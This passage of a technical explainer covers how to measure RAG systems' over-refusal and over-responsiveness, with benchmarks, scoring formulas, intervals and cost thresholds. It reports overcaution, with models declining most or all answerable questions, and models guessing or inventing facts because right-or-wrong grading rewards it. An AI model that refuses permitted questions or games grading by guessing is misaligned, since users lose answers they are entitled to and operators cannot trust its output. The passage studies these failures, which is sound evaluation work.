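| FLAMe, a smaller model trained for rating | 87.8% | 85.3% | 93.5% | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 87.0% | 88.5% | 87.1% | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 82.6% | 93.8% | 72.6% | Yes |
| String matching | 80.9% | 87.0% | 75.8% | Yes |

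The entailment model checks whether the context entails the reference answer, and string matching checks whether the answer's words appear in the context. Both failed to identify about a quarter of the sufficient contexts. One reason is that a context can support a plausible answer that differs from the reference, for example when two people share a name. String matching can also accept a passage where the right words appear for an unrelated reason. Still, it did well for such a crude method and is a reasonable first check when reference answers exist.

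Because FLAMe has a small context window, the researchers cut the documents into 1,600-token pieces and labeled the whole context sufficient if any single piece was sufficient. This could mislabel a sufficient context as insufficient when the answer depends on facts in two different pieces.

The 93% figure is encouraging but rests on a small sample. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 96%, so Gemini's lead over FLAMe is less certain than it looks. Gemini's eight mistakes, four in each direction, also limit what a test can detect. A model that answered every answerable question and declined all the others would still appear to make each type of error about 7% of the time if it were scored against labels of this quality. An operator who wants to measure lower rates needs people to check the labels, starting with the questions where the model's decision and the label disagree.

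The labeler may also be less accurate on harder questions. When Joren and colleagues applied the Gemini labeler to MuSiQue, it classified 55.4% of the contexts as insufficient, although they had used only the part of the dataset that its creators consider answerable. Either many of those contexts are insufficient, or the labeler often mislabels contexts when a question combines up to four facts. The 93% figure doesn't show which explanation is right, because the hand-labeled pairs came from four other datasets.

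### Damaging passages that answer the question

A test needs unanswerable questions as well as labels. Muhamed and colleagues make the questions by introducing a defect into an answerable question or its passage. Their benchmark, *RefusalBench*, covers six kinds.

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | "Bat" could mean the animal or the sports equipment |
| Contradiction | The context gives revenue as both $10 million and $12 million |
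| Missing information | The question asks for a chief executive whose name is absent |
| False premise | The question concerns a company's nonexistent "Mars division" |
| Wrong level of detail | The question asks for a city's average income, but the context has two salaries |
| Wrong kind of question | The question asks which painting is more beautiful, but the context gives only their dimensions |

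Each defect comes in three intensities. At low intensity, a competent model should answer despite the defect, so a refusal counts as an error. This setting is valuable because a model that declines at the first sign of a defect will fail it. Medium intensity creates a clear gap that calls for a refusal, and high intensity creates a severe one, often a logical paradox.

The researchers wrote 176 instructions for introducing defects, about ten for each combination of kind and intensity. Four language models carried out the instructions, then all four checked every result against seven criteria. A question entered the benchmark only if all four approved it. Top-performing models had answered the starting questions correctly, so a later failure probably comes from the defect. The process produced 1,600 questions with single passages and 1,506 with several documents.

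Requiring unanimity was reasonable because the individual checks were unreliable. On the single-passage set, models approved an average of 91.0% of their own questions and 82.1% of other models' questions. Claude 4 Sonnet, however, approved 75.7% of its own questions, while the other models approved 97.3% of them. Some pairs of checkers agreed barely more often than chance. Even after this filter, a human expert who reviewed 180 questions from each set passed only 93.1% of the single-passage questions and 88.3% of the multi-document ones.

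Requiring all the checkers to agree also has a drawback, because it removes borderline cases, which real users will certainly supply. Questions with ambiguity or missing information were the hardest to generate successfully, and missing information is the defect that matters most to many operators. Muhamed and colleagues also acknowledge that artificial defects may not reflect how messy real documents are, and that all the checkers could miss the same problems.

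### Asking about facts newer than the sources

*DECLINECRAFT* leaves the searchable documents unchanged and draws its unanswerable questions from pages created later. The searchable wiki dates from March 2025 and has 2,642 pages, and the questions come from 170 pages created between April 2025 and September 2026. It excludes older pages that editors had only updated, since much of their content would already be in the searchable wiki.

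To write an unanswerable question, a language model takes three random passages from the old wiki and invents a short scenario, such as a player riding a horse across the plains. A search then finds passages from the new pages that resemble the scenario. The model lists facts that appear in one of these passages but not in the closest old passages, and turns one fact into a question. It writes answerable questions by the same steps using old pages, which keeps the two groups similar in style.

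A different model then checked that the old wiki contained neither the fact nor an answer to the question. The researchers also read every unanswerable question and replaced 21 malformed ones, including one about a creeper wielding a diamond sword. They allowed at most ten questions per page so that a few long pages could not dominate the dataset, which ended up with 700 answerable and 300 unanswerable questions.

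An operator with dated files can easily copy this method by hiding everything added after a certain day and asking about the hidden material. The cut-off can be any date if the model must answer only from the documents, but if it may also use its memory, the hidden facts must be newer than its training data.

### Writing questions for an existing collection

Peng, Choubey and colleagues (2024), in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, built a tool called UAEval4RAG that generates unanswerable requests for any document collection. It covers six categories:

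- underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?" with no place named
- false presuppositions, such as asking when the first Disney resort in Georgia opened
- nonsensical requests, such as "How do I turn purple into time?"
- requests for a format the system cannot handle, such as a photo from a text-only system
- requests that raise safety concerns
- out-of-database requests, which fit the subject but have no answer in the collection

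For the first five categories, a language model reads a random passage, writes a request and explains why it fits the category. A second prompt checks the result. For out-of-database requests, the tool extracts key phrases from the collection, finds recent news about them and writes questions from the news. It then searches the collection and keeps a question only if none of the retrieved passages answers it. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two collections and found that 92% matched their category.

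The search-based check labels an answerable question as unanswerable if the search misses a passage that contains the answer. Drawing questions from recent news makes this error less likely but doesn't rule it out, since an older document may already contain the fact.

The categories also differ greatly in difficulty. With a collection based on the TriviaQA question set, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 17% of the underspecified requests and 81% of the out-of-database ones, compared with 30% and 95% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. An average over all six categories therefore depends on how many requests of each kind the test includes. The desired response also varies. A system can acceptably answer an underspecified request with a clarifying question, but it should answer a request for a photo by saying that it cannot provide one. An operator mainly concerned with missing information should report the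 out-of-database results separately and use a different test for safety.

### Wording that gives the label away

If only the unanswerable questions contain words such as "new" or "recently", a model can decline them without reading the documents. Atharva Thakur and colleagues therefore rejected any draft question that contained such words, a month or a recent year. They did not show the list of rejected terms to the model that wrote the questions, because doing so in a pilot had made the wording stiffer and the answerable and unanswerable questions easier to tell apart.

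They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the words of the question alone. Its AUROC was 0.80 with every word included, and fell to 0.57, only slightly better than chance, when they removed the words that appear in wiki page titles.

The higher figure is partly unavoidable, since questions about new items have to name them. But it means a model could score well by declining whenever a name is unfamiliar. That is a poor rule for a company whose files are full of internal product names. A test set can guard against this by including answerable questions about obscure names and unanswerable questions about famous ones.

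### Answers that leak into training data

A model can answer a question about a recent event from memory if its training data includes news of that event. *DECLINECRAFT* tested for such leaks by asking the models its 300 unanswerable questions without documents. It used GPT-OSS 120B's score of 19.8% as the benchmark for good guessing, because that model's training data predates all the new pages. No model with an unknown training cut-off scored higher, so the test found no evidence of leakage.

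This audit would detect a large leak but could miss a small one. The other model families averaged between 7.6% and 15.5%, so a model could learn a few of the answers in training and still score below 19.8%. Comparing a model's results on pages created before and after its release would be a more sensitive test.

Under a documents-only rule, leakage does not change the labels, but it makes over-responsiveness look harmless because the answers the model should have withheld are correct.

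*RefusalBench* deals with leakage by generating new questions for each evaluation. Muhamed and colleagues justify this with a bound on the error of a fixed test. Let Δ be the largest gap that has opened between a model's expected score on the original kind of question and its expected score on current ones. For a test with *n* questions, the probability that the measured score is ever off by more than ε is at most

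2 exp(−2n(ε − Δ)²)

as long as Δ is smaller than ε. Once Δ reaches ε, the bound offers no assurance, however many questions the test contains. Fresh questions avoid that problem, though a developer could still train a model on the same 176 kinds of defect.

### Irrelevant documents that are too easy

The unhelpful documents in a test should be on topic, because real search engines return pages on the right topic. Pairing a question about the Olympics with a page about plumbing tests very little. Song and colleagues chose passages that resembled the ones supporting the answer. *RefusalBench* goes further, using damaged passages that can match the original in almost everything except the crucial detail.

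In *DECLINECRAFT*, the scenarios make the task harder by drawing the search toward the passages they were based on, which have nothing to do with the missing fact. The search returned at least one of these passages for 71.3% of the unanswerable questions. Removing the scenarios raised the share of unanswerable questions that models correctly declined from 50.9% to 57.4%, and the share rose for all ten models tested. A test made of short, bare questions would therefore overstate how well a system handles users who describe their situation first.

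*Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems on Unanswerable, Uncheatable, Realistic, Multi-hop Queries* (ECIR 2026) warns that systems can often answer questions meant to require several facts without connecting those facts. For example, a question might ask when a certain film's director was born. If the documents contain only one birth date, a model can pick it without establishing who directed the film. Adding several other directors' birth dates removes this shortcut.

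### Questions the sources answer in part

Suppose the user asks when the 2022 Winter Olympics ended and which country won the most gold medals, and the documents contain only the date. Song and colleagues would call this question answerable, because the documents support at least one claim. Joren and colleagues would call the context insufficient, because it lacks some of the information needed for a definitive answer. A refusal would therefore be scored as wrong under the first definition and correct under the second.

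The most useful response here gives the date and explains that the documents do not cover the medals, but a test with only two labels cannot represent this partial answer. The problem grows with longer answers. For ELI5, a set of questions that call for explanations, Song and colleagues split each reference answer into three claims and count the question as answerable if the documents support at least one. Their accuracy score adjusts for this, though, by counting only the supported claims.

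An operator can split compound questions and label each part, or add a third label for partly answerable questions. If the operator adds the third label, the test should check that the model answers the part its sources support and identifies what is missing.

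## Measuring both errors with answered ratios

Once every test question has a label, an evaluator can measure the two errors by counting. The simplest count ignores the labels. The answered ratio (AR), which Song and colleagues use to measure responsiveness, is

AR = (questions the model answers) / (all test questions)

To connect this ratio to the two errors, let π be the share of test questions that are answerable. Let *a* be the share of answerable questions that the model answers, and *b* the share of unanswerable questions that it answers. In a test of *N* questions, the model answers *aπN* answerable questions and *b*(1 − π)*N* unanswerable ones. Adding these and dividing by *N* gives

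AR = π*a* + (1 − π)*b*

The answered ratio is therefore a weighted average of *a*, the answer rate on answerable questions, and *b*, the answer rate on unanswerable ones. Over-refusal is 1 − *a* and over-responsiveness is *b*. A perfect model has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so its answered ratio equals π, the share of answerable questions. Song and colleagues accordingly expect a good model's answered ratio to be close to π, but a bad model's ratio can be just as close.

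### Why a matching ratio proves little

Subtracting π from both sides of the equation gives

AR − π = (1 − π)*b* − π(1 − *a*)

The first term on the right is the share of all questions that get over-responsive answers, and the second is the share that get over-refusals. The gap between AR and π is the difference between these two shares.

A large gap between the answered ratio and π, the share of questions that are answerable, guarantees many errors. Song and colleagues tested models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need several short answers. Their test had 610 answerable questions and 338 unanswerable ones, so π was 64.3%. A version of Llama 3.2 3B trained with FRONT, a method that teaches models to find supporting quotes before writing a cited answer, answered 903 of the 948 questions. Only 610 were answerable, so at least 293 of its answers were over-responsive. Llama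 3 8B, given two worked examples and an instruction to apologize when the documents lacked an answer, answered just 14 questions, so it over-refused at least 596.

A gap of zero means only that the model made both errors the same number of times. With the same kind of prompt, Llama 3.2 1B answered 61.0% of the answerable questions and 58.9% of the unanswerable ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. Yet its overall answered ratio was 60.2%, about four points below π. The gap was small because it reflects only the difference between the model's 238 over-refusals and its 199 over-responsive answers, which is 39.

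The other models in this table have answered ratios even closer to 64.3%.

| Model on ASQA | AR | *a* | *b* | Errors of both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, worked examples | 60.2% | 61.0% | 58.9% | 437 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, worked examples | 63.2% | 64.6% | 60.7% | 421 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 63.8% | 73.8% | 45.9% | 315 |
| Llama 2 7B, Trust-Align | 65.3% | 76.7% | 44.7% | 293 |

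The last two models learned from examples that included refusals. Song and colleagues developed the Trust-Align method. Fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B changed its answered ratio by less than four points but removed more than a quarter of its errors.

The answered ratio is still useful for monitoring a live system, because it requires no labels. A sudden drop shows that something has changed, but the operator has to label a sample of recent questions to find out what. The search step may have started missing documents, or users may have started asking about things the documents don't cover.

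### The grounded-refusal score

Song and colleagues summarize the decision to answer or decline in a single number, grounded-refusal F1. It combines precision and recall for each decision. Precision for answering is the share of the model's answers that went to answerable questions, and recall is *a*. Precision for declining is the share of its refusals that fell on unanswerable questions, and recall is 1 − *b*. The F1 for each decision is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall:

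F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The grounded-refusal score is the plain average of the F1 for answering and the F1 for declining.

In counts, each F1 is twice the number of correct decisions, divided by the number of times the model made that decision plus the number of times it should have. Llama 3.2 1B with worked examples answered 571 questions, of which 372 were answerable. It declined 377, of which 139 were unanswerable. Its scores were

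F1 for answering = 2 × 372 / (571 + 610) = 63.0%

F1 for declining = 2 × 139 / (377 + 338) = 38.9%

grounded-refusal F1 = (63.0% + 38.9%) / 2 = 50.9%

On a scale from 0 to 100 this may look like a half-decent result. To see how little it means, consider a program that never reads the question and answers at random 60.2% of the time. Both of its split answer rates would be 60.2%, and its expected scores would be approximately

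F1 for answering = 2π·AR / (π + AR) = 62.2%

F1 for declining = 2(1 − π)(1 − AR) / ((1 − π) + (1 − AR)) = 37.6%

The average is 49.9%, so the model scored one point above random answering. A fine-tuned GPT-4o scored 68.6% on the same questions. Much of the range between 0 and 100 is irrelevant in practice, and a published score is hard to interpret without the random baseline for the same answered ratio.

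### The score depends on the mix of questions

The baseline also changes with the share of answerable questions. These are the scores of two useless strategies on the three main test sets that Song and colleagues used. QAMPARI's questions ask for lists, and ELI5's ask for explanations.

| Test set | Answerable questions | Always declining | Always answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 64.3% | 26.3 | 39.2 |
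| QAMPARI | 29.5% | 41.3 | 22.8 |
| ELI5 | 20.7% | 44.2 | 17.1 |

Always declining scores higher on ELI5 because most of its questions are unanswerable. Llama 2 7B with worked examples declined all 948 ASQA questions, and Llama 3 8B declined all 1,000 ELI5 questions. Llama 3 8B scored 44.2 on ELI5 this way, while GPT-4, which did answer questions, scored 37.0 with its default prompt.

Changing the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions can also reverse the ranking of two systems, even if each system's answer rate on each type of question stays the same. In this invented example, one system is cautious and the other is responsive.

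| System | *a* | *b* | Score with ASQA's mix | Score with ELI5's mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 60% | 10% | 70.6 | 75.2 |
| Responsive | 90% | 40% | 76.1 | 63.1 |

Neither system changed its behavior between the last two columns. A ranking by grounded-refusal F1 therefore applies only to test sets with a similar share of answerable questions.

Something similar happened with real responses when Song and colleagues changed their labeling method. They normally count a question as answerable only if a document contains the text of a reference answer and an entailment model confirms that the document supports it. The second check matters for a question about how many state parks Virginia has. The reference answer is 38, but one document contains "38" only in a statement about 38 miles of the Appalachian Trail.

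Without the entailment check, half of ASQA's 338 unanswerable questions became answerable, raising π to 82.2%. This change in labels reversed the ranking of two models on grounded refusal, although their responses were the same as before. The score of Llama 3 8B with worked examples and the default prompt rose from 55.6 to 64.5, while the score of its Trust-Align version fell from 65.5 to 57.6. Song and colleagues report that their overall trends held under the looser labels, and Trust-Align did keep its lead on their broader trust score, which also covers answers and citations.

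Even on one test set, models with similar summary scores can behave differently. On ASQA, the Trust-Align versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3 8B scored 66.4 and 65.5. The 3B model answered 89.0% of the answerable questions and 57.7% of the unanswerable ones, while the 8B model answered 68.2% and 35.2%. An operator would choose between them based on which error is worse, which the summary score does not measure.

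### Rebuilding the counts from published figures

Papers often report an answered ratio and a summary score in the main text and put the split rates in an appendix, if they report them at all. If a paper gives AR, π and *a*, a reader can calculate the missing rate:

*b* = (AR − π*a*) / (1 − π)

For the FRONT version of Llama 3.2 3B, AR is 95.25% and *a* is 98.69%. The model therefore answered 0.9525 × 948 = 903 questions, of which 0.9869 × 610 = 602 were answerable and the other 301 were unanswerable. For the Trust-Align version, AR is 77.85% and *a* is 89.02%, so it answered 738 questions, 543 answerable and 195 unanswerable.

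| Outcome on ASQA | FRONT | Trust-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable, answered | 602 | 543 |
| Answerable, declined (over-refusal) | 8 | 67 |
| Unanswerable, answered (over-responsiveness) | 301 | 195 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 37 | 143 |

Trust-Align gave 106 fewer over-responsive answers than FRONT but 59 more over-refusals. It still answered more than half of the questions it should have declined. These results are much easier to see in the counts than in the grounded-refusal scores, which were 49.5 for FRONT and 66.4 for Trust-Align.

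Because the paper gives its figures to two decimal places, this calculation recovers the exact counts. If the paper had rounded AR and *a* to whole percentages, the estimate of *b* could be off by up to 2.3 points.

The counts also help interpret accuracy scores. Song and colleagues measure what share of the reference claims supported by the documents appears in each answer. They add up these shares over the answerable questions that the model answered, then divide by the total number of questions it answered. FRONT scores 52.9% on this measure and Trust-Align 54.6%, which they take as a sign that Trust-Align's individual answers are more complete.

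But FRONT's 301 answers to unanswerable questions score zero and still count in the denominator, which lowers its average. Dividing by only the answerable questions that each model answered gives 79.4% for FRONT and 74.2% for Trust-Align. FRONT's answers were more complete when the sources contained an answer, and its published score is lower because it answered too often. An accuracy score can therefore conflate the quality of a model's answers with its decision to answer.

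An operator can also put a different π into the equations to estimate how often each error would occur in deployment. On ASQA, over-responsive answers made up 20.6% of Trust-Align's responses and over-refusals 7.1%. If 90% of users' questions were answerable and the split rates stayed the same, over-responsive answers would fall to 5.8% of responses and over-refusals would rise to 9.9%. Users' questions differ from ASQA's, so the split rates will not stay exactly the same, but this is a better estimate than the ASQA totals.

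### Different names for the same rates

Researchers report *a* and *b* under many names, some as the share of errors and others as the share of correct decisions. *MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026), a study of question answering over Korean policy reports, counts "clean" refusals, in which the system declines without offering a substitute.

| Source | Rate on answerable questions | Rate on unanswerable questions |
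|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Recall for answering = *a* | Recall for declining = 1 − *b* |
| Thakur and colleagues (*DECLINECRAFT*) | Answerable attempt rate = *a* | Correct abstention rate = 1 − *b* |
| Muhamed and colleagues | False refusal rate = 1 − *a* | Missed refusal rate = *b* |
| NoMIRACL | Error rate = 1 − *a* | Hallucination rate = *b* |
| Khoeurn and colleagues | False-refusal rate = 1 − *a* | Clean-refusal rate = 1 − *b* |

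The matches hold only under each study's rules for labeling questions and responses. In *DECLINECRAFT*, for example, the correct abstention rate equals 1 − *b* only if premise denials count as answers. In *MARO*, both matches hold only if every response other than a clean refusal counts as an answer.

"Refusal accuracy" is easy to misread because it also depends on the reason a model gives for refusing. Muhamed and colleagues count a refusal as correct only if that reason, such as missing or contradictory information, matches the defect in the question or passage. A model that declines for the wrong reason lowers its refusal accuracy without increasing *b*. On their single-passage questions, GPT-4o missed only 4.3% of the refusals it should have made, but its accuracy at naming the reason was 54.1%. It also refused more than 60% of the answerable questions, so its low rate of missed refusals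 was due in large part to general caution.

The choice of denominator can also cause confusion. Trust-Align's 67 over-refusals on ASQA are 11.0% of the 610 answerable questions but 31.9% of its 210 refusals, and either figure could reasonably be called "the share of false refusals". The 11.0% is the over-refusal rate. The 31.9% measures how often a refusal is a mistake, and it would change with the mix of answerable and unanswerable questions even if the model behaved the same way.

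### Hedges

All these rates depend on classifying each response as either answering or declining, but many responses do some of both. Khoeurn and colleagues call a response a hedge if it acknowledges that evidence is missing but still offers adjacent or insufficient information, such as a figure for a different year or region. They compared a plain RAG system with their five-stage system, which plans the search, drafts several answers and checks the final one. The test had 90 answerable questions and 10 unanswerable ones. These are the results of the first of three runs.

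| System and questions | Clean refusal | Hedge | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-stage system, 10 unanswerable | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| Plain RAG, 10 unanswerable | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Five-stage system, 90 answerable | 0 | 1 | 89 |
| Plain RAG, 90 answerable | 18 | 0 | 72 |

If hedges count as answers, the five-stage system answered every unanswerable question, so *b* and AR are both 100%. If hedges count as declining, *b* is 10% and AR is 90%, which equals the share of answerable questions. Either result alone would mislead a reader about the system. Plain RAG never hedged in this run, so its rates are the same under both rules.

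Hedges are best reported as a separate category, with *b* calculated both ways. If an operator needs a single value of *b*, how hedges are counted should depend on who or what uses the output. A careful person may notice the warning and ignore the number beside it, but a program that extracts the first number will use it anyway. For an agent, hedges on unanswerable questions should therefore count as over-responsive.

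A refusal can mention related information without becoming a hedge. In the *Minecraft* example, Gemma's refusal included the wiki's list of leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor, which helps explain what was missing, but gave no armor value that the player could mistake for an answer. Adding that golden armor gives 7 points would have made the response a hedge, and estimating 7 points for copper would have made it an answer.

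### Partial answers

A response can also answer one part of a question and decline another. Song and colleagues define a refusal as a response with no claims or citations, so any partial answer counts as answering. This works reasonably well when the documents support the part the model answered, because the model's decision was sound and a separate accuracy score can show how much it left out.

The rule is less informative when the model answers only one part of a two-part question. If the documents cover both parts, the model has over-refused the other part, but *a* doesn't reflect the error. If the documents cover neither part, the whole response counts as over-responsive even though the model correctly refused one part. If each part has its own label, the evaluator can count the response to each part toward *a* or *b*, as with an ordinary question.

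People also sometimes find it hard to tell a refusal from an answer. In one example from Song and colleagues, a user asks who killed the man in *Thelma and Louise*. The response is that the search results give no clear answer, but it also includes the claim that the film ends with a shootout and a crash. The human annotators and GPT-4o labeled it a refusal. It would be an answer under the rule that a refusal contains no claims, and it might well be a hedge under the three-way scheme.

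### Premise denials and missing responses

Premise denials on unanswerable questions count as answers, so they increase *b*. Atharva Thakur and colleagues label a response a premise denial even when the model follows the denial with a guess. On answerable questions, they count premise denials as attempts, so a high *a* could include responses that wrongly insist an item does not exist. Those responses are wrong answers and should show up in the accuracy score.

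The choice of rule affects the published rates. With one round of search, the 40 configurations in *DECLINECRAFT* acknowledged missing information on an average of 56.4% of the unanswerable questions, so *b* was 43.6%. The 43.6% includes premise denials, so counting them as declining would reduce *b* even if the models' responses stayed the same. The reduction would be largest for models that often deny premises, such as those in the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next families.

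Some outputs contain no response to classify. In *DECLINECRAFT*, 1.9% of outputs reached the 16,000-token limit before giving a final answer. *DECLINECRAFT* excludes these from both split rates but scores them zero for accuracy. Song and colleagues exclude empty responses from their entire evaluation. Excluding missing responses is sensible if they are rare, but it can make a system that often fails to respond look better than its users would find it. Evaluators should report the number of missing responses alongside *a* and *b*.

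### Checking the classifier

Reading every response is slow, so most evaluators classify responses with a text-matching rule or a language model. Song and colleagues used approximate text matching when their prompt required a fixed refusal sentence. When the prompt left the wording open, two human annotators found that matching performed poorly, so the researchers switched to GPT-4o. Requiring a fixed sentence makes refusals easier to count, but it may also change how often the model declines.

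Khoeurn and colleagues used a keyword rule that marked a response as a clean refusal if it contained the Korean phrase for "cannot be confirmed" and was shorter than 400 characters. The rule counted longer responses with that phrase as hedges, along with responses containing any of seven other phrases about missing information. It matched human verdicts on whether a response was a refusal in 67 of 80 cases. Their language-model judge matched only 45, so they did not use its verdicts.

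Agreement rates can be misleading if one category is much more common than the other, because two raters would then often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The keyword rule's observed agreement was 83.8% and its kappa was 0.675 (95% interval 0.50 to 0.83). The agreement and kappa imply a chance agreement of 50%. These results support the count of clean refusals moderately well. But no person checked the boundary between hedges and answers, and the five-stage system's results depend on that boundary.

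The judge in *DECLINECRAFT*, a Gemma 4 model, did better. It labeled each response as an abstention, a premise denial or an attempted answer, and matched the majority of three human annotators on 96% of 70 responses. The sample is small, so the true agreement could plausibly be between about 88% and 99%. Most disagreements were over responses that first stated a lack of information and then denied the premise. The sample had similar numbers of each label, so agreement could be higher or lower for a model that produces a different mix.

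An operator can run the same check by having people classify a sample of responses without seeing the automatic labels. The sample should include many borderline responses, since an automatic judge that classifies obvious cases correctly can still misclassify most hedges.

### How precise one rate is

Tests often contain few unanswerable questions, which makes *b* imprecise. Plain RAG's perfect record on ten unanswerable Korean questions does not show that it would decline every such question. The usual formula for a 95% interval, *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), gives a width of zero when a model makes no errors, which is clearly wrong. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. For an observed rate *p* on *n* questions, with *z* = 1.96, it is

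(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The system refused all ten unanswerable questions, and Khoeurn and colleagues report an interval from 72% to 100% for that refusal rate. Its over-responsiveness on similar questions could therefore be as high as 28%. The system also wrongly refused 18 of 90 answerable questions, an over-refusal rate of 20% with an interval from 13% to 29%.

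Larger tests narrow the range. Trust-Align's 195 over-responsive answers to ASQA's 338 unanswerable questions give a *b* of 57.7%, with an interval from 52.4% to 62.8%. An operator needs at least 73 unanswerable questions to show that *b* is below 5%, and at least 381 to show that it is below 1%, even if the system answers none of them.

For Llama 3.2 1B with worked examples, the gap between *a* and *b* was 2.1 points, with an approximate 95% interval from −4.4 to 8.6. The interval includes zero, so the test gives no good evidence that the model could tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

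Running the same questions again does not solve the problem of a small test, because repeated runs only measure how much a model's responses vary. Measuring how well the result generalizes requires new questions. Khoeurn and colleagues ran each system three times, but they calculated a separate interval for each run instead of treating ten questions as thirty. The intervals are also too narrow if the classifier makes mistakes or if some of the "unanswerable" questions have answers in the documents, because the calculation treats every label as correct.

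## Choosing how readily the model should answer

Even when *a* and *b* are known accurately, how cautious a model should be also depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does, and on what users do after the model declines. An operator who roughly estimates these can find the threshold with a short calculation.

### A threshold from costs

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, giving it earns on average

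*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

This is above zero only when

*p* > *c* / (1 + *c*)

If wrong answers do no harm (*c* = 0), the threshold is 0 and the model should always guess. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good (*c* = 1), the model should answer only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. If it does four times as much harm (*c* = 4), the threshold is 80%.

Declining is rarely worth exactly 0. If it is worth *d* points, the condition becomes

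*p* > (*c* + *d*) / (1 + *c*)

For example, suppose a right answer saves an employee ten minutes, a wrong answer wastes forty, and reading a refusal takes one minute. In units of ten minutes, *c* is 4 and *d* is −0.1, so the threshold is 78%. If the refusal also names a colleague who knows the answer, and this saves the employee five minutes overall, *d* is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 90%. The model should therefore refuse more often when its refusals are more useful.

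C. K. Chow published the rule in 1970, in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, for machines that classify patterns and can reject doubtful ones. The machine picks the most probable class but rejects the pattern if that probability is below a threshold, which depends on how bad an error is compared with a rejection. Chow showed that no other rule makes fewer errors at the same rejection rate, provided the machine knows the true probabilities. A language model's confidence can be far from the true probability, and Zhou and colleagues found that it shifts with the documents supplied. An operator therefore has to check how often answers at a given confidence level are right.

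The definition of "right" also depends on the rule for answerable questions. Under a documents-only rule, *p* is the probability that the sources support the answer, so a correct date recalled from memory counts as an error.

The mix of questions matters too. Take again the invented model whose scores average 60 on answerable questions and 40 on unanswerable ones, with a standard deviation of 10. Assume that its answers to answerable questions are always right and its answers to unanswerable ones always wrong. If π is the share of answerable questions and declining is worth 0, the best score threshold is

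50 + 5 ln(*c*(1 − π)/π)

With *c* = 4 and equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, the score threshold is about 57. If 90% of the questions are answerable, it falls to about 46. The model needs an 80% chance of being right in both cases, but a middling score is better evidence that a question is answerable when most questions are. An operator who tunes the threshold on a test full of unanswerable questions will probably make the live system too cautious.

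### Why ordinary tests reward guessing

Most benchmarks set *c* at 0. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) argues that this helps explain why models still invent facts after training meant to stop them. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than declining. The same incentive applies when a model uses retrieval and the search finds nothing useful.

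The researchers checked ten widely used benchmarks, including GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for declining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade responses from 1 to 10, but under its rubric "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains invented details.

Two invented models show how much the scoring matters. Each faces the same 100 questions.

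| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined | Plain accuracy | Score at *c* = 1 | Score at *c* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 54 | 6 | 40 | 54% | 48 | 30 |
| Guessing | 62 | 38 | 0 | 62% | 24 | −90 |

The guessing model has higher accuracy but scores much worse under either penalty. The two could be the same model under different instructions, since the guessing model may just be guessing at the 40 questions that the other declined. It got eight of those right, or 20%, so guessing at them is worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.25. A developer who chose by accuracy would pick the guessing model, which gives more than six times as many wrong answers.

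Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This penalty is the cost rule solved for *c*. A target of 50% gives a penalty of 1, 75% gives 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2) and 90% gives 9. Some human exams already state a penalty for wrong answers, such as India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT.

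Earlier tests penalized wrong answers without telling the model by how much. Under such tests, no single imperfect model can be best in general, because the ranking depends on the penalty each tester picks. If the model is told the target *t*, one model could be best at every setting by declining more often as *t* rises, and a tester could check whether its error rate actually falls. The researchers also want these targets added to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, since a few specialized hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many that reward guessing.

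Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal's three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know") ignore how serious an error is and how strongly the model hedged. A biography with one wrong date would be penalized as much as one that is entirely invented. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect real harm, which differs between applications, so any target in a general benchmark is somewhat arbitrary. A hospital can't tell from a good result at *t* = 50% how the model behaves at 90% unless the test covers both.

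The causal claim is also less certain than the arithmetic. Counting benchmarks shows what they reward, but not how much of a model's guessing comes from developers trying to raise those scores. Training rewards can push a model toward guessing even if its developers ignore leaderboards. These doubts do not justify right-or-wrong grading for a system whose users need to know when an answer is missing.

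### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis has built a widely reported test with a penalty. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics, from law to software. Models get no documents or tools, so the test measures parametric knowledge and says little about how well a model judges its sources. The main score is

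100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions)

Declining and partly correct answers earn 0. This amounts to *c* = 1, so a model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions are vaguer than the scoring. They tell the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than a wrong answer. A model could easily take this as a stricter standard than 50%.

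At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that scored zero by declining every question would have come fourth. In the table below, the shares of wrong answers, the last column, and all scores except the top one are calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Score | Right, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
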